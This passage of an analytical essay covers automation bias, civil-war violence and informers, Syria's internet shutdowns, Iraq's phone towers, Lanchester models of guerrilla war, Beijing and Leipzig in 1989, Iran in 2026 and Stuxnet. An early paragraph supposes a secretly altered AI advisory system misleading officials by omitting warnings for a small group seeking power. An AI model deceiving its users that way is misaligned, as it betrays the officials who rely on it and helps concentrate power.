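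How readily people follow such advice seems to depend on how much they know about AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were more inclined to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, so the result is only a rough guide to how trained officers would behave.

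Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc studied officials more directly, in three Dutch experiments published in 2023. Participants received advice about personnel decisions from either an algorithm or a human expert. The first two experiments tested members of the public and the third tested 1,345 civil servants, and neither group followed the algorithm more than the expert. In the second experiment, participants were more willing to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not do this, possibly because a recent scandal over a discriminatory government algorithm had made them more careful.

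A machine can mislead officials even if they trust it no more than they trust an expert. McLaughlin's aide told the Commission that he had looked to the CIA's analyst "for answers", and she was sincere but wrong. Anyone who could secretly alter a system that officials trusted to the same degree, including a small group seeking power, could mislead them without making it unusually persuasive, simply by having it leave out a warning that a busy official was unlikely to look for.

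## Targeted and untargeted killing in Syria's civil war

A government fighting rebels among its own population mostly wants informers to give it names, whereas the CIA wanted Curveball to tell it about weapons. When Syrians rose against President Bashar al-Assad in 2011, his government had an air force, tanks and several intelligence services, but its opponents lived among millions of people who looked like them. The government had enough force to kill almost anyone it could identify, but where it couldn't identify its opponents, it could either leave them alone or shell the whole neighbourhood.

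### Why people inform

The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas explained this choice in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006). Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa, in *Fearon–Kalyvas Model* (2025), still count the book among the most influential contributions to their field. Kalyvas distinguishes selective violence, aimed at particular people for what they have done, from indiscriminate violence, which hits people because of their group or where they live. Studies of Syria call the two "targeted" and "untargeted". An armed group that wants to stop villagers from helping the enemy has good reason to kill selectively, because coercion, in Schelling's sense, works only if people who don't help the enemy can expect to be left alone.

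To kill selectively, an armed group has to know who fed a rebel or carried a message. Neighbours know this and soldiers from elsewhere don't, so armed groups in civil wars everywhere ask people to denounce one another. The book's chapter *A Theory of Irregular War I* makes no assumptions about which side people prefer. A farmer who hates the government may still inform for money or because he has quarrelled with his neighbour, while a loyal farmer may keep quiet because the rebels come back at night. Whether people inform depends largely on who could punish them for it, and so on who controls the village.

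Kalyvas divides a country at war into five zones of control. For killing by the government, his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

| Who controls the area | Are there people to inform on? | Do neighbours dare to inform? | Expected killing by the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, fully | Hardly any | Yes | Little |
| Government, mostly | Some | Yes | Selective |
| Neither side | Many | No | Little |
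| Rebels, mostly | Many | Rarely | Indiscriminate |
| Rebels, fully | Nearly everyone | No | Indiscriminate |

Kalyvas makes the surprising prediction that few suspected traitors will be killed in the most contested villages, because nobody there dares to supply the names. He checked the theory against villages in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, during the fighting of 1943 and 1944, and found broadly this pattern.

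In the "control-collaboration model" that Kalyvas (2012) describes in *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War*, control comes first because an armed group gets names by having enough men in a village to protect the people who talk. Armed groups therefore use force to get information as well as using information to direct force, which is close to the opposite of the claim that control of violence reduces to control of information. This also makes the usual test hard to apply, because sending in another battalion changes both a group's force and its information.

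Many of the names will be wrong, since people also denounce their personal enemies. But a false denunciation can serve the armed group as well as a true one if the village believes it, because selective killing deters people as long as they believe the killers chose their victims for a reason.

Armed groups often kill indiscriminately, which is odd if selective violence works better. In *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, Kalyvas argues that they do it mainly because it takes far fewer resources. An artillery battery can shell a town from a hill, whereas a network of informers takes years to build and needs troops to guard it. He thinks indiscriminate killing often backfires, because people who may be killed whatever they do have little reason to stay away from the rebels, who may at least protect them.

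### Internet access and state killing in Syria

The Syrian government could use Facebook accounts and mobile phones to get names from towns where no informer would have dared to visit a police station. It used commercial spyware, employed hackers, and sometimes tortured people for their passwords. It could also shut down internet access, which in 2011 depended mainly on one state-owned provider.

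In *Repression Technology*, the political scientist Anita Gohdes (2020) studied how this power related to state killings by comparing parts of Syria with different levels of internet access. She drew on lists of the dead compiled by Syrian and international groups, which documented 191,369 killings between March 2011 and April 2014, according to slides by Gohdes (2014). Many entries describe how the person died. A program trained on hand-sorted examples used these descriptions to classify killings as targeted or untargeted. A death by shelling would normally be untargeted, for instance, while the execution of someone the security forces had singled out would be targeted.

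A larger share of the killing was targeted where people could get online than where the government had restricted access. Gohdes argues that the government learns whom to kill by monitoring internet traffic, so cutting the connection hampers the opposition but also deprives the government of this knowledge. In a CPH Tech Policy Brief of May 2024, which summarises her book *Repression in the Digital Age*, she adds that digital surveillance mattered less where the regime had "boots on the ground" and could gather intelligence in the traditional way. This fits Kalyvas's argument well, because intercepted messages were most useful to the government where it had too few men to make informing safe.

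The pattern doesn't prove that internet access caused the difference. The government decided which areas to disconnect, and may have disconnected the ones it already meant to bombard. Reports from a town without internet may also contain less detail, which could make some targeted killings look untargeted.

An earlier study, *Pulling the plug* (Gohdes 2015), examined nationwide shutdowns, of which Syria had seven between 2011 and 2014. According to EFF, a digital rights group, it covered documented killings by the government on each day from March 2011 to September 2013. The statistical model allowed for the level of violence on preceding days, giving the most weight to the most recent. Kelberg's *War in the age of the smartphone* quotes the study's estimates that violence was 26.3 per cent higher on the day before a shutdown and 8.6 per cent higher during it, with an average increase of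 almost 47 per cent over the whole window.

One obvious explanation is that the government wanted to hide massacres. Gohdes tested this by estimating how many killings nobody had recorded, using the overlap between separate lists of the dead. Suppose one list has 100 names, another has 80, and 40 names appear on both. The first list caught half of the people on the second, so it probably caught about half of all the dead, which puts the total near 200. If shutdowns hid massacres, the unrecorded share should have risen when the internet was down. Writing in Good Authority, Gohdes reports no systematic change, so either the government was not trying to hide massacres or it was failing. (She reads Iran's shutdown of November 2019, when security forces were killing protesters, as partly a cover-up.)

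Gohdes thinks the Syrian government cut the internet to stop rebels from coordinating while it attacked them. Killing increased most in regions where the two sides were fighting each other directly, and the increase began before the shutdown, as one would expect if both were part of a planned offensive. But in that case the offensive, rather than the loss of communications, may account for most of the extra deaths. She measured killings, not towns captured, so we can't tell from her figures how much a blackout helped the army. The government evidently saw long blackouts as harmful to itself. Her policy brief notes that short disruptions let a state stifle its opponents without a lasting "information vacuum", which could endanger the regime.

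### Mobile phones in Iraq

The Syrian government took information from people who didn't want to give it. In Iraq, American and Iraqi government forces also relied on willing informants. Phones made informing safer because a villager could send a text message from home instead of meeting a soldier where the neighbours might see.

Phones helped insurgents too, by letting them coordinate ambushes and set off bombs from a distance. In *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, Shapiro and Weidmann (2015) tried to find out which side phones helped more. Insurgents in Iraq apparently thought phones helped them more. They attacked water and electricity supplies but spared the phone network, and even threatened companies that were slow to put up masts. The Taliban in Afghanistan took the opposite view and ordered companies to turn off their towers at night.

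Shapiro and Weidmann had the locations and opening dates of 2,416 mobile phone towers and the military's records of 168,730 attacks on Coalition and Iraqi government forces between 2004 and 2009. They first examined month-to-month changes in 63 districts. In their most demanding model, an increase of 1.8 towers in a district was associated with 1.1 fewer attacks the next month, a fall of about 10 per cent. The effect faded after about two months.

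Shapiro and Weidmann then compared the 120 days before and after each tower opened. Some towers brought a signal to new places, while others only added capacity where phones already worked. Attacks dropped only around the towers that brought new coverage. If companies had simply been good at guessing where violence was about to fall, attacks should have dropped around both kinds. Where at least half of a tower's area was newly covered, the number of attacks fell by about 0.67 per fifteen days relative to the other towers. Shapiro and Weidmann put the typical reduction at about 40 per cent of the average level. When they counted only towers whose area was at least 90 per cent newly covered, the estimate was smaller and could have been due to chance.

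They think tips from civilians explain most of this, although the military's records of tips are secret. Intercepted calls mainly help soldiers find senior insurgents, who operate over a wide area, so interception alone should have reduced violence across a district but not especially near a new tower. Roadside bombs fell most clearly. Attacks with mortars and similar weapons, which insurgents can fire from a distance, rose in some comparisons, so some insurgents may have changed their methods to avoid people who could report them.

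A cellphone tower cost between $50,000 and $200,000, far less than keeping a platoon of American soldiers in Iraq for a year. For an army that already had plenty of soldiers there, this is strong evidence for the margin version of the reduction claim. A government with few soldiers shouldn't expect the same result, because a tip about a bomb factory is useless unless somebody can raid it. An earlier study of Africa, which Shapiro and Weidmann discuss, found that new cellphone coverage raised the probability of a recorded conflict in the following year by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. They suggest that many African governments can't act on what people tell them, although part of the increase may only reflect better reporting from places with phones.

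### What information is worth in soldiers

Simple models of combat put a number on the value of information, at the price of some drastic assumptions. The best known comes from the English engineer Frederick Lanchester, whose equations, according to Fain (1977), in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, military modellers widely use to calculate losses. Let A and B be the numbers of soldiers on two sides, and let a and b be the number of enemies that each of their soldiers puts out of action per day. If both sides can see and aim at each other, their losses are:

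dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Dividing one equation by the other shows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the fight, so the sides are evenly matched when aA² = bB². This result is called the square law. To be evenly matched, a side outnumbered N to 1 needs soldiers N² times as effective, so 100 men facing 300 must each be nine times as deadly as an opponent. Numbers are squared because a larger side fires more shots and the enemy must also shoot more people to destroy it.

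The law assumes that everyone is within range of everyone else, that soldiers move on to a new target as soon as they hit one, and that nobody retreats, surrenders or gets reinforcements. It also assumes that everyone knows where the enemy is.

Guerrillas try to make sure that the other side does not know. In *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (1962), Seymour Deitchman considered guerrillas who attack from hiding. They can see the regular soldiers and aim at them, while the regulars can only fire into the area where they think the guerrillas are. With R regulars and G guerrillas, the equations become:

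dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rRG

The second equation has an extra G because the regulars don't know where the guerrillas are. A shot fired blindly into a wood is more likely to hit somebody if the wood is full of people, so the regulars' success depends on the number of guerrillas. Dividing the equations as before gives rR dR = g dG, and the sides are even when rR² = 2gG.

Suppose there are 100 guerrillas, with g = 0.1 and r = 0.0002. The regulars then need √(2 × 0.1 × 100 / 0.0002), or about 316 men, to break even. If they knew where the guerrillas were and could aim with the same effectiveness of 0.1, they would need only 100. Knowing where to shoot is therefore worth 216 soldiers in this fight. The answer changes with the number of guerrillas:

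| Guerrillas | Regulars needed if they can aim | Regulars needed if they fire blind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 158 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 316 | 3.2 |
| 400 | 400 | 632 | 1.6 |

Information multiplies an army's strength most when its enemies are few and well hidden, which is why a handful of fighters can tie down a large army. At 1,000 guerrillas the advantage of information disappears, because firing blindly into such a crowded area works as well as aiming, though the assumptions behind this result probably no longer make sense at that number.

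In the model, 400 regulars beat the 100 guerrillas even without the information they need to aim, so that information isn't necessary for winning. But without it, the regulars lose about 135 men by the time they have killed 90 guerrillas, compared with about 13 if they could aim.

Deitchman's equations leave out civilians. Suppose 2,000 civilians live in the same area as 100 guerrillas, and can neither leave nor find better shelter than the guerrillas. Blind fire hits everyone at the same rate, so by the time the regulars have killed 90 guerrillas, they have also killed 1,800 civilians. Real towns have cellars and people flee, so the proportion of civilians killed would usually be lower, but a government that shells a district because it doesn't know who its enemies are is likewise accepting civilian deaths in order to kill those enemies.

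Deitchman's model leaves out that guerrillas tend to slip away when they are losing, which makes them harder to destroy than the equations imply. It also leaves out that regular troops can learn where shots are coming from. Deitchman himself thought regulars could win with suitable weapons and tactics.

### When killing civilians makes new enemies

In Deitchman's model, the army's fire is either aimed or unaimed, and civilian deaths don't affect the fighting. Moshe Kress and Roberto Szechtman changed both assumptions in *Why Defeating Insurgencies Is Hard* (2009). In their model, the quality of intelligence varies, so some of the army's fire hits insurgents and the rest hits civilians, and civilian deaths drive people to join the insurgency.

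An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Take the same 100 guerrillas and 2,000 civilians, and suppose that every five civilian deaths produce one new guerrilla. An army that kills 21 people at random will on average kill one guerrilla and 20 civilians. Those 20 deaths bring in four recruits, so the insurgency grows by three. Sending more troops to kill at random only makes it grow faster. To break even, the army needs good intelligence for one killing in eight. Out of 24 deaths, three are then guerrillas it knew about, and the other 21 are one guerrilla and 20 civilians as before, so four recruits replace the four guerrillas killed.

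Intelligence may also get scarcer as the insurgents become fewer, because there is less activity to notice. The army could then reduce the insurgency to a certain size but no further. INFORMS's *Mathematical Model Shows Why Defeating Insurgent Groups Like Taliban is So Difficult* (2009) reports a similar result for the full model, in which even good intelligence may only contain an insurgency.

Whether force can make up for a lack of information depends on how survivors react, and the evidence on that is mixed. In Iraq, Luke Condra and Jacob Shapiro found that insurgent attacks increased after Coalition forces killed civilians and decreased after insurgents did, as if people were withholding tips from whichever side had hurt them. In Chechnya, Jason Lyall found that insurgent attacks fell in villages that Russian artillery had shelled, compared with similar villages that it had not. *The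 bombing of hospitals and local violence dynamics in civil wars* (Schwab, Krause and Massoud, 2023) describes the strategic effect of harming civilians as persistently debated, and the later journal version of their work on Syria, *The Bombing of Hospitals and Rebel Responses in Civil War* (2025), still calls the existing findings contradictory. Perhaps backlash depends on whether survivors have anywhere to go. They can join the rebels if the rebels hold territory nearby, but they may be unable to if an army has surrounded their town.

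The Syrian government could rely on untargeted violence because it had aircraft and artillery, received Russian and Iranian help, and was willing to kill very large numbers of civilians. It retook most of the country's big cities, though it fell to a rebel offensive in December 2024. Better information would have let it fight with fewer men and changed who died, but it could keep fighting without it. A government that cared more about civilian lives, or depended on voters who did, would have needed much more information before using the same weapons.

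## Soldiers facing crowds in Beijing and Leipzig in 1989

Unlike Assad's army, a government facing a mass protest has no trouble finding its enemies, because they gather in public, often in the same square every day. The ruler usually has more than enough weapons to kill them, but he can't be sure that his soldiers will fire on their own countrymen. Two communist governments had to find out in 1989 whether their soldiers would. In Beijing, the army shot its way through the city on the night of 3 June. Four months later, in the East German city of Leipzig, armed units let the crowd walk past.

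The Beijing protests began in April, after the death of Hu Yaobang, a reformist former leader of the Communist Party. By 17 May more than a million people had gathered around Tiananmen Square, according to China Brief's *The Tiananmen Massacre Remembered at 30 Years*. Its author, Larry Wortzel, was an American military attaché in Beijing at the time of the protests. Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, decided on 17 May to impose martial law.

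### The general who would not go

Major General Xu Qinxian commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite force based about 90 miles from Beijing. For decades his refusal to lead it into the capital was known mainly from rumours and a few interviews. Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025) reports that a six-hour video of his court martial appeared online on 25 November 2025. Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates the trial to 17 March 1990. According to The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025), the historian Wu Renhua checked the details before posting his copy, and two other historians of the protests saw no reason to doubt it. The footage is very probably genuine, but Xu may not have told his judges the whole truth.

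Xu was in hospital with a kidney stone when his superiors called him in on the afternoon of 18 May. According to the court transcript in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), they wanted 15,000 men in Beijing by 20 May, with 200 to 300 armoured vehicles, weapons and ammunition. Xu asked what "other weapons" meant and was told heavy machine guns. He objected that this was a mass political movement and needed a political solution. If the leaders had to use the field army, he said, they should keep it in the suburbs as a deterrent. He warned that good and bad people were mixed in the crowd, and that whoever carried out the task might become "a sinner of history". He added that his superiors had the power to dismiss him as well as appoint him.

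But Xu did pass the order on. He telephoned the 38th's political commissar from the operations room and told him that he would not take part himself. Torigian (2026), in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment*, adds that fellow officers persuaded Xu to change his mind the next day, and that he even began giving instructions for the move. It was too late, because Yang Shangkun, who ran the Central Military Commission's daily business, had decided the night before to remove him. The court sentenced Xu to five years in prison.

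The video corrects some of the older stories. One says that Xu checked into hospital to avoid the order, but he had already been there for two days. Another says that he rejected the order because it was not in writing. Xu told the court he had only said a written order would be better, since he had a poor memory. He also denied witnesses' claims that he had said such an order should come from the state and not the party. Torigian suspects that Xu did mention the legislature but never questioned the party's command of the army.

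Xu commanded the 38th, one of the strongest armies in China, and lost it overnight, without a shot, because everyone above and below him expected it to obey whoever replaced him. It set out for Beijing without him on 20 May. In his own defence, he argued that the soldiers would have enforced martial law whether or not he led them.

The leadership worried that other commanders might copy Xu. Torigian asks what would have happened if every commander had refused, and there were certainly misgivings within the military. Seven retired generals wrote a letter asking for a peaceful solution. Jacobs and Buckley (2014), in *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light*, describe copies of a petition by senior commanders circulating in Beijing, but nobody could tell where it came from or whether it was real, which weakened its effect. A former party researcher told them that Deng and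 his allies also disconnected many of the "red phones" that senior officials used to talk to one another. Xu was alone when he received his orders, which were given orally, and Wu thinks the leadership may have briefed other generals one at a time too, so that they could not share their doubts.

Generals ordered to suppress a crowd face the same coordination game as officers in a coup. Each has to guess what the others will do, because a general who refuses alone goes to prison, but twenty who refuse together may save the city. If the doubters had been able to telephone one another, the crackdown would have been at much greater risk, even with the same troops under their command. It might still have gone ahead, because Deng had enormous prestige among the officers and most of them saw defying him as defying the party.

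Hundman and Parkinson, in *When Do They Shoot?*, find that officers ordered to suppress protest tend to weigh their relationship with the commander who gave the order and how carrying it out would affect the people they have ties with. This fits Xu fairly well. It also suggests why cutting the phones could have only a limited effect, since an officer's ties to his home region or his old unit don't depend on a telephone line.

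### Two attempts on the same city

The army tried to enter Beijing twice, which makes the events close to a natural experiment. On 20 May it came from all directions, under orders not to fire on civilians. Tens of thousands of residents blocked the main junctions and stopped the columns. Chen Guang, then a 17-year-old soldier in one of them, told Jacobs and Buckley that his convoy of 10,000 men sat on the road for three days. Residents brought the soldiers food, took them to toilets, and kept explaining why the students were right. Students took turns speaking, with one replacing another who had gone hoarse.

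The commanders pulled the troops out, partly because they feared that the men might waver. For about ten days the soldiers lived in camps on the outskirts and studied Deng's speeches. Their officers told them that a small minority bent on overthrowing the party had organised the protests. The lessons had mixed results. On 31 May Yang Baibing, the army's political chief, told officers that the men were baffled by how many of the public had joined in. Li Xiaoming, a radar operator in the 39th Group Army, recalled learning that his unit must not fire the first shot.

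The soldiers' beliefs had changed somewhat by 3 June. But that morning, according to China Brief, an unarmed regiment from Tianjin marched towards the square, and citizens turned it back at the second ring road. In the evening armed columns set out with orders to reach the square "at any cost". According to Wu, the leaders approved live fire at about half past nine or ten, and by the next morning the army held the square. The residents were the same people in the morning and the evening, and the soldiers had been through the same fortnight of lessons, but only the evening's troops had bullets and permission to use them. The comparison isn't perfect, since the units were different and the evening force was far larger, but it strongly suggests that the order to shoot made the difference.

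In both May and June, Beijing residents knew roughly where the army's columns were and put buses across the road in front of them. The Nation's *Remembering Tiananmen Square*, an eyewitness account by Robin Munro of Human Rights Watch, describes squads of young men on motorcycles, the "little flying tigers", who carried news around the city. The roadblocks were enough to stop the army in May, but in June it drove armoured vehicles through the buses and shot people who stood behind them. Better warning would have brought more people to the barricades, and probably more of them would have died.

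Nobody knows how many people died. The government first put the deaths at about 300, including soldiers, and later at about 200, including 36 students. Munro thought the total might be as high as a thousand, most of them workers and other residents on the western approach roads, not students in the square. A doctor connected with the Chinese Red Cross told the American embassy that 2,600 had died.

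### How few have to shoot

The army obeyed less consistently than the result suggests. When Xu Feng, the commander of the 116th Division, learned of the bloodshed, he kept most of his men in the eastern suburbs and pretended that his radio had failed. Li, who served under him, remembered frantic voices asking where the division was. Munro watched soldiers at one junction climb down from their trucks and wander off in tears. He also cites a newspaper report of a confidential speech in which Yang Baibing admitted that 111 officers had seriously breached discipline and 1,400 soldiers had dropped their weapons and run away. President Xi Jinping has since told officers that "not a single soldier was swayed by the enemy" in 1989, which is hard to reconcile with Yang's figures.

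The 1,400 were less than one per cent of the 180,000 to 250,000 troops mobilised. Li estimated that fewer than one soldier in a thousand fired into a crowd, though he was guessing, and most of his own division stayed out of the worst of the violence. If he was roughly right, around 200 men did most of the killing. Deng needed only a few hundred soldiers who would shoot, and a much larger number who would neither join the crowd nor turn their guns on the ones shooting.

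The indoctrination was aimed at soldiers' opinion of the protest, but the beliefs that mattered were rather different. Wang Yongli, who rode with the 38th, said that nobody told the men to shoot. The crowd threw bricks and attacked vehicles with iron bars. The soldiers fired in the air, and then, frightened and furious, they lowered their rifles toward the crowd. The 38th became notorious for its bloody advance under a new commander, even though its previous general, Xu, had refused his orders. Its officers had been made to assemble and condemn him, and Munro suspects that his arrest left other units eager to prove their zeal. If soldiers' opinion of the protest had decided who fired, the 38th should have been among the gentler units.

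Soldiers' expectations about other soldiers came closer to deciding the outcome. Li set off that night with a semi-automatic rifle and extra ammunition because he had heard that the 38th might have mutinied and that his unit might have to fight it. The rumour was false. If the 38th had changed sides, the outcome would have depended on a battle between two armies, not on what soldiers had been taught about counter-revolutionaries.

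### Leipzig, 9 October

East Germany's rulers had applauded the crackdown in Beijing, and the country's parliament had passed a resolution supporting the Chinese government. In Leipzig, where crowds marched each Monday after prayers at St Nicholas's church, people understood this support as a warning. On 6 October the local newspaper printed a letter from the commander of a factory militia, who promised to defend socialism, if necessary with weapons in hand. Rumours spread that the hospitals were clearing beds and stocking up on blood.

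About 70,000 people came anyway. The forces and orders in the two cities compare roughly like this:

| | Beijing, 20 May | Beijing, 3–4 June | Leipzig, 9 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the way | Tens of thousands at the main junctions | Residents along the approach roads, students in the square | About 70,000 marchers |
| Forces | First wave of about 50,000 planned | 180,000 to 250,000 mobilised | About 8,000 police, soldiers and militia |
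| Orders on shooting | Do not fire on civilians | Live fire approved that evening | No known order to fire |
| Civilian deaths | Few or none | Estimates from about 200 to 2,600 | None |

East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, had demanded that the security forces prevent further disturbances, but he was vague about how. That afternoon six well-known local men, including the conductor Kurt Masur and three party officials, wrote an appeal for calm, which loudspeakers broadcast across the city. The acting party chief in Leipzig, Helmut Hackenberg, saw the size of the crowd and telephoned Berlin for a decision. Egon Krenz, the Politburo member responsible for security, said he would ring back. When he didn't, Hackenberg and the police chief ordered their men to pull back and act only in self-defence. Krenz finally rang later and approved what they had already done.

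Masur's appeal over the loudspeakers probably helped to keep the marchers peaceful, and the police learned from it that part of the local party wanted no violence. But it would have counted for much less if Krenz had phoned at six with an order to clear the ring road. In China, more powerful men than those behind the Leipzig appeal had urged the leaders to hold back, and they did not prevent the crackdown.

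Available force doesn't explain the difference either. Leipzig had about one armed man for every nine marchers, which is few if they use truncheons but ample if they use automatic weapons. Going by Li's guess about Beijing, a few dozen willing men could have killed hundreds in Leipzig. It is less certain that the men would have been willing. Some militiamen failed to report for duty, and many of those who did had colleagues or relatives in the march.

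The clearest difference is that Deng decided soldiers should shoot and no leader in East Berlin did. Each decision depended on what the leaders expected to happen. Deng had fought through a civil war alongside many of the army's senior men, and had no foreign patron to ask. Honecker's state depended on the Soviet Union, which kept more than 300,000 troops in East Germany and had sent tanks to put down a rising there in 1953. In 1989 Gorbachev kept those troops in their barracks. If a crackdown had gone wrong, the East German leaders would have been alone with a hostile population and a conscript army they couldn't be sure of.

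The outcome in Leipzig depended on Soviet backing as well as temperament. If Moscow had said that its troops would support a crackdown, Krenz's telephone call might have come sooner and been quite different, even with the same 8,000 men on the street. But that message could have worked only because the Soviet tanks existed. The East Germans lacked a credible promise of more force.

Leipzig also shows how a government reveals information by not shooting. In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), the political scientist Susanne Lohmann treats each Monday's turnout as a signal from which people at home learned how many others were discontented. On 9 October they also learned that people could march and come home unhurt. Two East German activists filmed the crowd from a church tower and smuggled the tape out, so people at home could watch it on West German television the next evening.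 More than 100,000 marched the following Monday. Honecker lost power two days later, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

### From fear to spin

In *Spin Dictators* (2022), the economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman argue that shooting protesters has become a less common way to stay in power, and that many autocrats now rule mainly by managing opinion. Such a ruler holds elections, tolerates a few critical newspapers that hardly anybody reads, and persuades most people that he is competent. Open violence would undermine that impression, because it suggests that he can't win people over.

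They measured this by sorting autocrats who stayed in office for at least five years by the decade in which they took power. To count as a "spin dictator", a leader had to allow some opposition parties and some critical media, and his state had to commit fewer than ten political killings a year and hold fewer than 1,000 political prisoners. Of those who took power in the 1970s, 13 per cent qualified, compared with 53 per cent in the 2000s. The share of "fear dictators", who rule by open violence, fell from 60 per cent to under 10 per cent over the same period.

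If these rulers keep control with television stations where their predecessors used firing squads, the reduction claim is much stronger. But they can still use force, and a count of killings can't distinguish a ruler who doesn't need violence from one whose subjects are deterred by memories of it. China has not killed protesters in Beijing on a similar scale since 1989. But China Brief notes that the party enlarged the paramilitary People's Armed Police and set up riot units so that it would not have to call on the army again. *Xi says China needs ‘indomitable fighting spirit,’ praises Tiananmen crackdown* (Zhuang, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Xi publicly praised the decision to crack down. Guriev and Treisman's figures are therefore good evidence about how autocrats govern from day to day, but much weaker evidence about what keeps them in power when persuasion fails.

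### Iran, January 2026

Persuasion had largely failed in Iran by the end of 2025. Shopkeepers in Tehran closed their shops on 28 December after the currency collapsed, and within days crowds across the country were calling for the end of the Islamic Republic. On 8 January 2026 the government cut off the internet and much of the telephone network. Security forces did most of the killing that night and the next. The government later put the dead at 3,117, including members of its own forces. HRANA, a US-based Iranian human rights group that checks deaths case by case, had confirmed about 7,000 by February and was still reviewing thousands more. Some reports citing health ministry officials gave totals above 30,000, which nobody has been able to confirm.

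Iran's rulers had already shot protesters in 2019 and 2022, so they are not spin dictators who went back to fear, and their case doesn't contradict the trend. It does support the objection, since the state had failed to persuade a large part of the population but kept power because enough of its men fired on protesters.

Iran's internet blackout probably helped the government. It made it harder for protesters to gather and to learn what was happening in the next town, and it delayed any outside count of the dead. But as with the shutdowns in Syria, it coincided with the assault, so its separate effect is hard to measure. Two comparisons suggest that it was secondary. More than a thousand foreign journalists were in Beijing on the night of 3 June 1989, and the army went ahead anyway. In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off nearly all of the country's internet for five days, but the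 army would not fire on the crowds in Cairo, and President Hosni Mubarak fell within two weeks of the connection being restored. Iran's government would most likely have cleared the streets even with the internet on, though with more diplomatic damage. If its guards had refused, the blackout would not have kept it out of Mubarak's position.

The sufficiency claim therefore fails badly against a ruler with enough soldiers who will shoot. The protesters in Beijing had the city's sympathy and good warning of the army's movements, but neither stopped a column that was prepared to kill. The necessity claim survives in Hume's form, because the soldiers who shoot must still expect that the rest of the army won't turn on them. This does constrain a ruler, but less than Hume's readers might hope, since a few hundred men can be enough if the others stand aside. Even Xu Feng, who disobeyed in Beijing,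 only kept his division out of the way. Machines that cannot refuse would loosen the constraint further.

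## Malware and bombs against Iran's nuclear programme

Iran's government was able to put down a revolt with gunfire in January 2026, but it has not been able to protect its nuclear plants from foreign attack. The United States and Israel attacked them with malware from about 2007 and with bombs in 2025. Both campaigns targeted the same kind of machine, and both hit the site at Natanz, in central Iran. The comparison is imperfect because the programme had grown a great deal in between, but few other targets have been attacked with malware alone and later with overwhelming force.

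The machines were centrifuges for enriching uranium. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need 3 to 5 per cent, and bombs usually need about 90. Iran raises the proportion by spinning uranium gas in tall, thin cylinders, which it links into groups called cascades. The rotors turn so fast that a small fault can shatter them.

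### False readings at Natanz

American and Israeli intelligence almost certainly built the malware, known as Stuxnet, though neither government has admitted it. The control system at Natanz was not connected to the internet, so somebody had to carry the code in, probably on a memory stick. Once inside, the code searched for the industrial controllers that ran the centrifuges.

An early version of Stuxnet was active by late 2007, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). It closed valves in six of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant, so that pressure built up and strained the rotors. A later version changed the rotors' speed instead. Both versions hid the attack by showing the operators normal readings. The centrifuges were an old design, the IR-1, which often broke anyway, so technicians who found wrecked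 machines could put the damage down to ordinary breakdowns.

Few attacks have relied so completely on command information. The attackers used no explosives; their code broke the machines by misusing Iran's own motors and valves. If the operators had seen true readings instead of false ones, they would probably have stopped the machines and looked for the fault, and the code would have broken fewer of them.

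But the attack required much more than programming. Its designers had to know how Iran had arranged its cascades, and they reportedly tested the code on real centrifuges of a similar design. Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) cites forensic evidence that development took five years.

### A thousand centrifuges

In November 2009 Natanz had 8,692 installed centrifuges, its highest total so far, according to the Christian Science Monitor. By February 2010, international inspectors' reports showed that Iran had disconnected about 1,000 of them. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, infer that these machines had broken and note that the losses were high even for the IR-1 centrifuge. They called their assessment preliminary, and nobody outside Iran can say exactly how many of the failures Stuxnet caused.

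Iran soon replaced the machines. Officials in the Obama administration estimated that its programme had been delayed by 18 months to two years. Sceptics thought the delay was much shorter, because the remaining centrifuges kept adding to Iran's stock of enriched uranium throughout 2010. The dispute is hard to settle because outsiders don't know how fast the programme would otherwise have grown.

Stuxnet lost most of its value once people knew about it. It had apparently spread by accident to computers far from Natanz, where a Belarusian antivirus firm found it in June 2010. But delaying Iran's nuclear programme may not have been the attackers' only aim. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* compares the intricate early version of Stuxnet with the simpler later one, and concludes that between 2008 and 2009 the attackers realised they had something much bigger than a way to slow Iran down.

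Saboteurs later turned to explosives. Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* describes a blast and fire at Natanz in July 2020 that destroyed about three-quarters of a new plant for assembling centrifuges. More blasts followed in April 2021. Within days Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, its highest level yet and most of the way to weapons grade. Iran might have done this eventually anyway, but the sabotage at least gave it an occasion.

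### Bombs on Natanz and Fordow

Israel began a twelve-day air campaign on 13 June 2025. Its aircraft wrecked the above-ground enrichment plant at Natanz and the power supply to the underground one, and Israeli attacks killed senior generals and more than a dozen nuclear scientists. But Israel could not destroy Fordow, a smaller plant deep inside a mountain. Although Israel had studied the site for years, it had no bomb heavy enough to reach the centrifuge halls and no aircraft able to carry one.

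On 22 June seven American B-2 stealth bombers dropped fourteen bombs weighing more than 13 tonnes each, twelve on Fordow and two on Natanz. An American submarine fired more than two dozen cruise missiles at Isfahan, where Iran processed uranium and stored much of its enriched stock.

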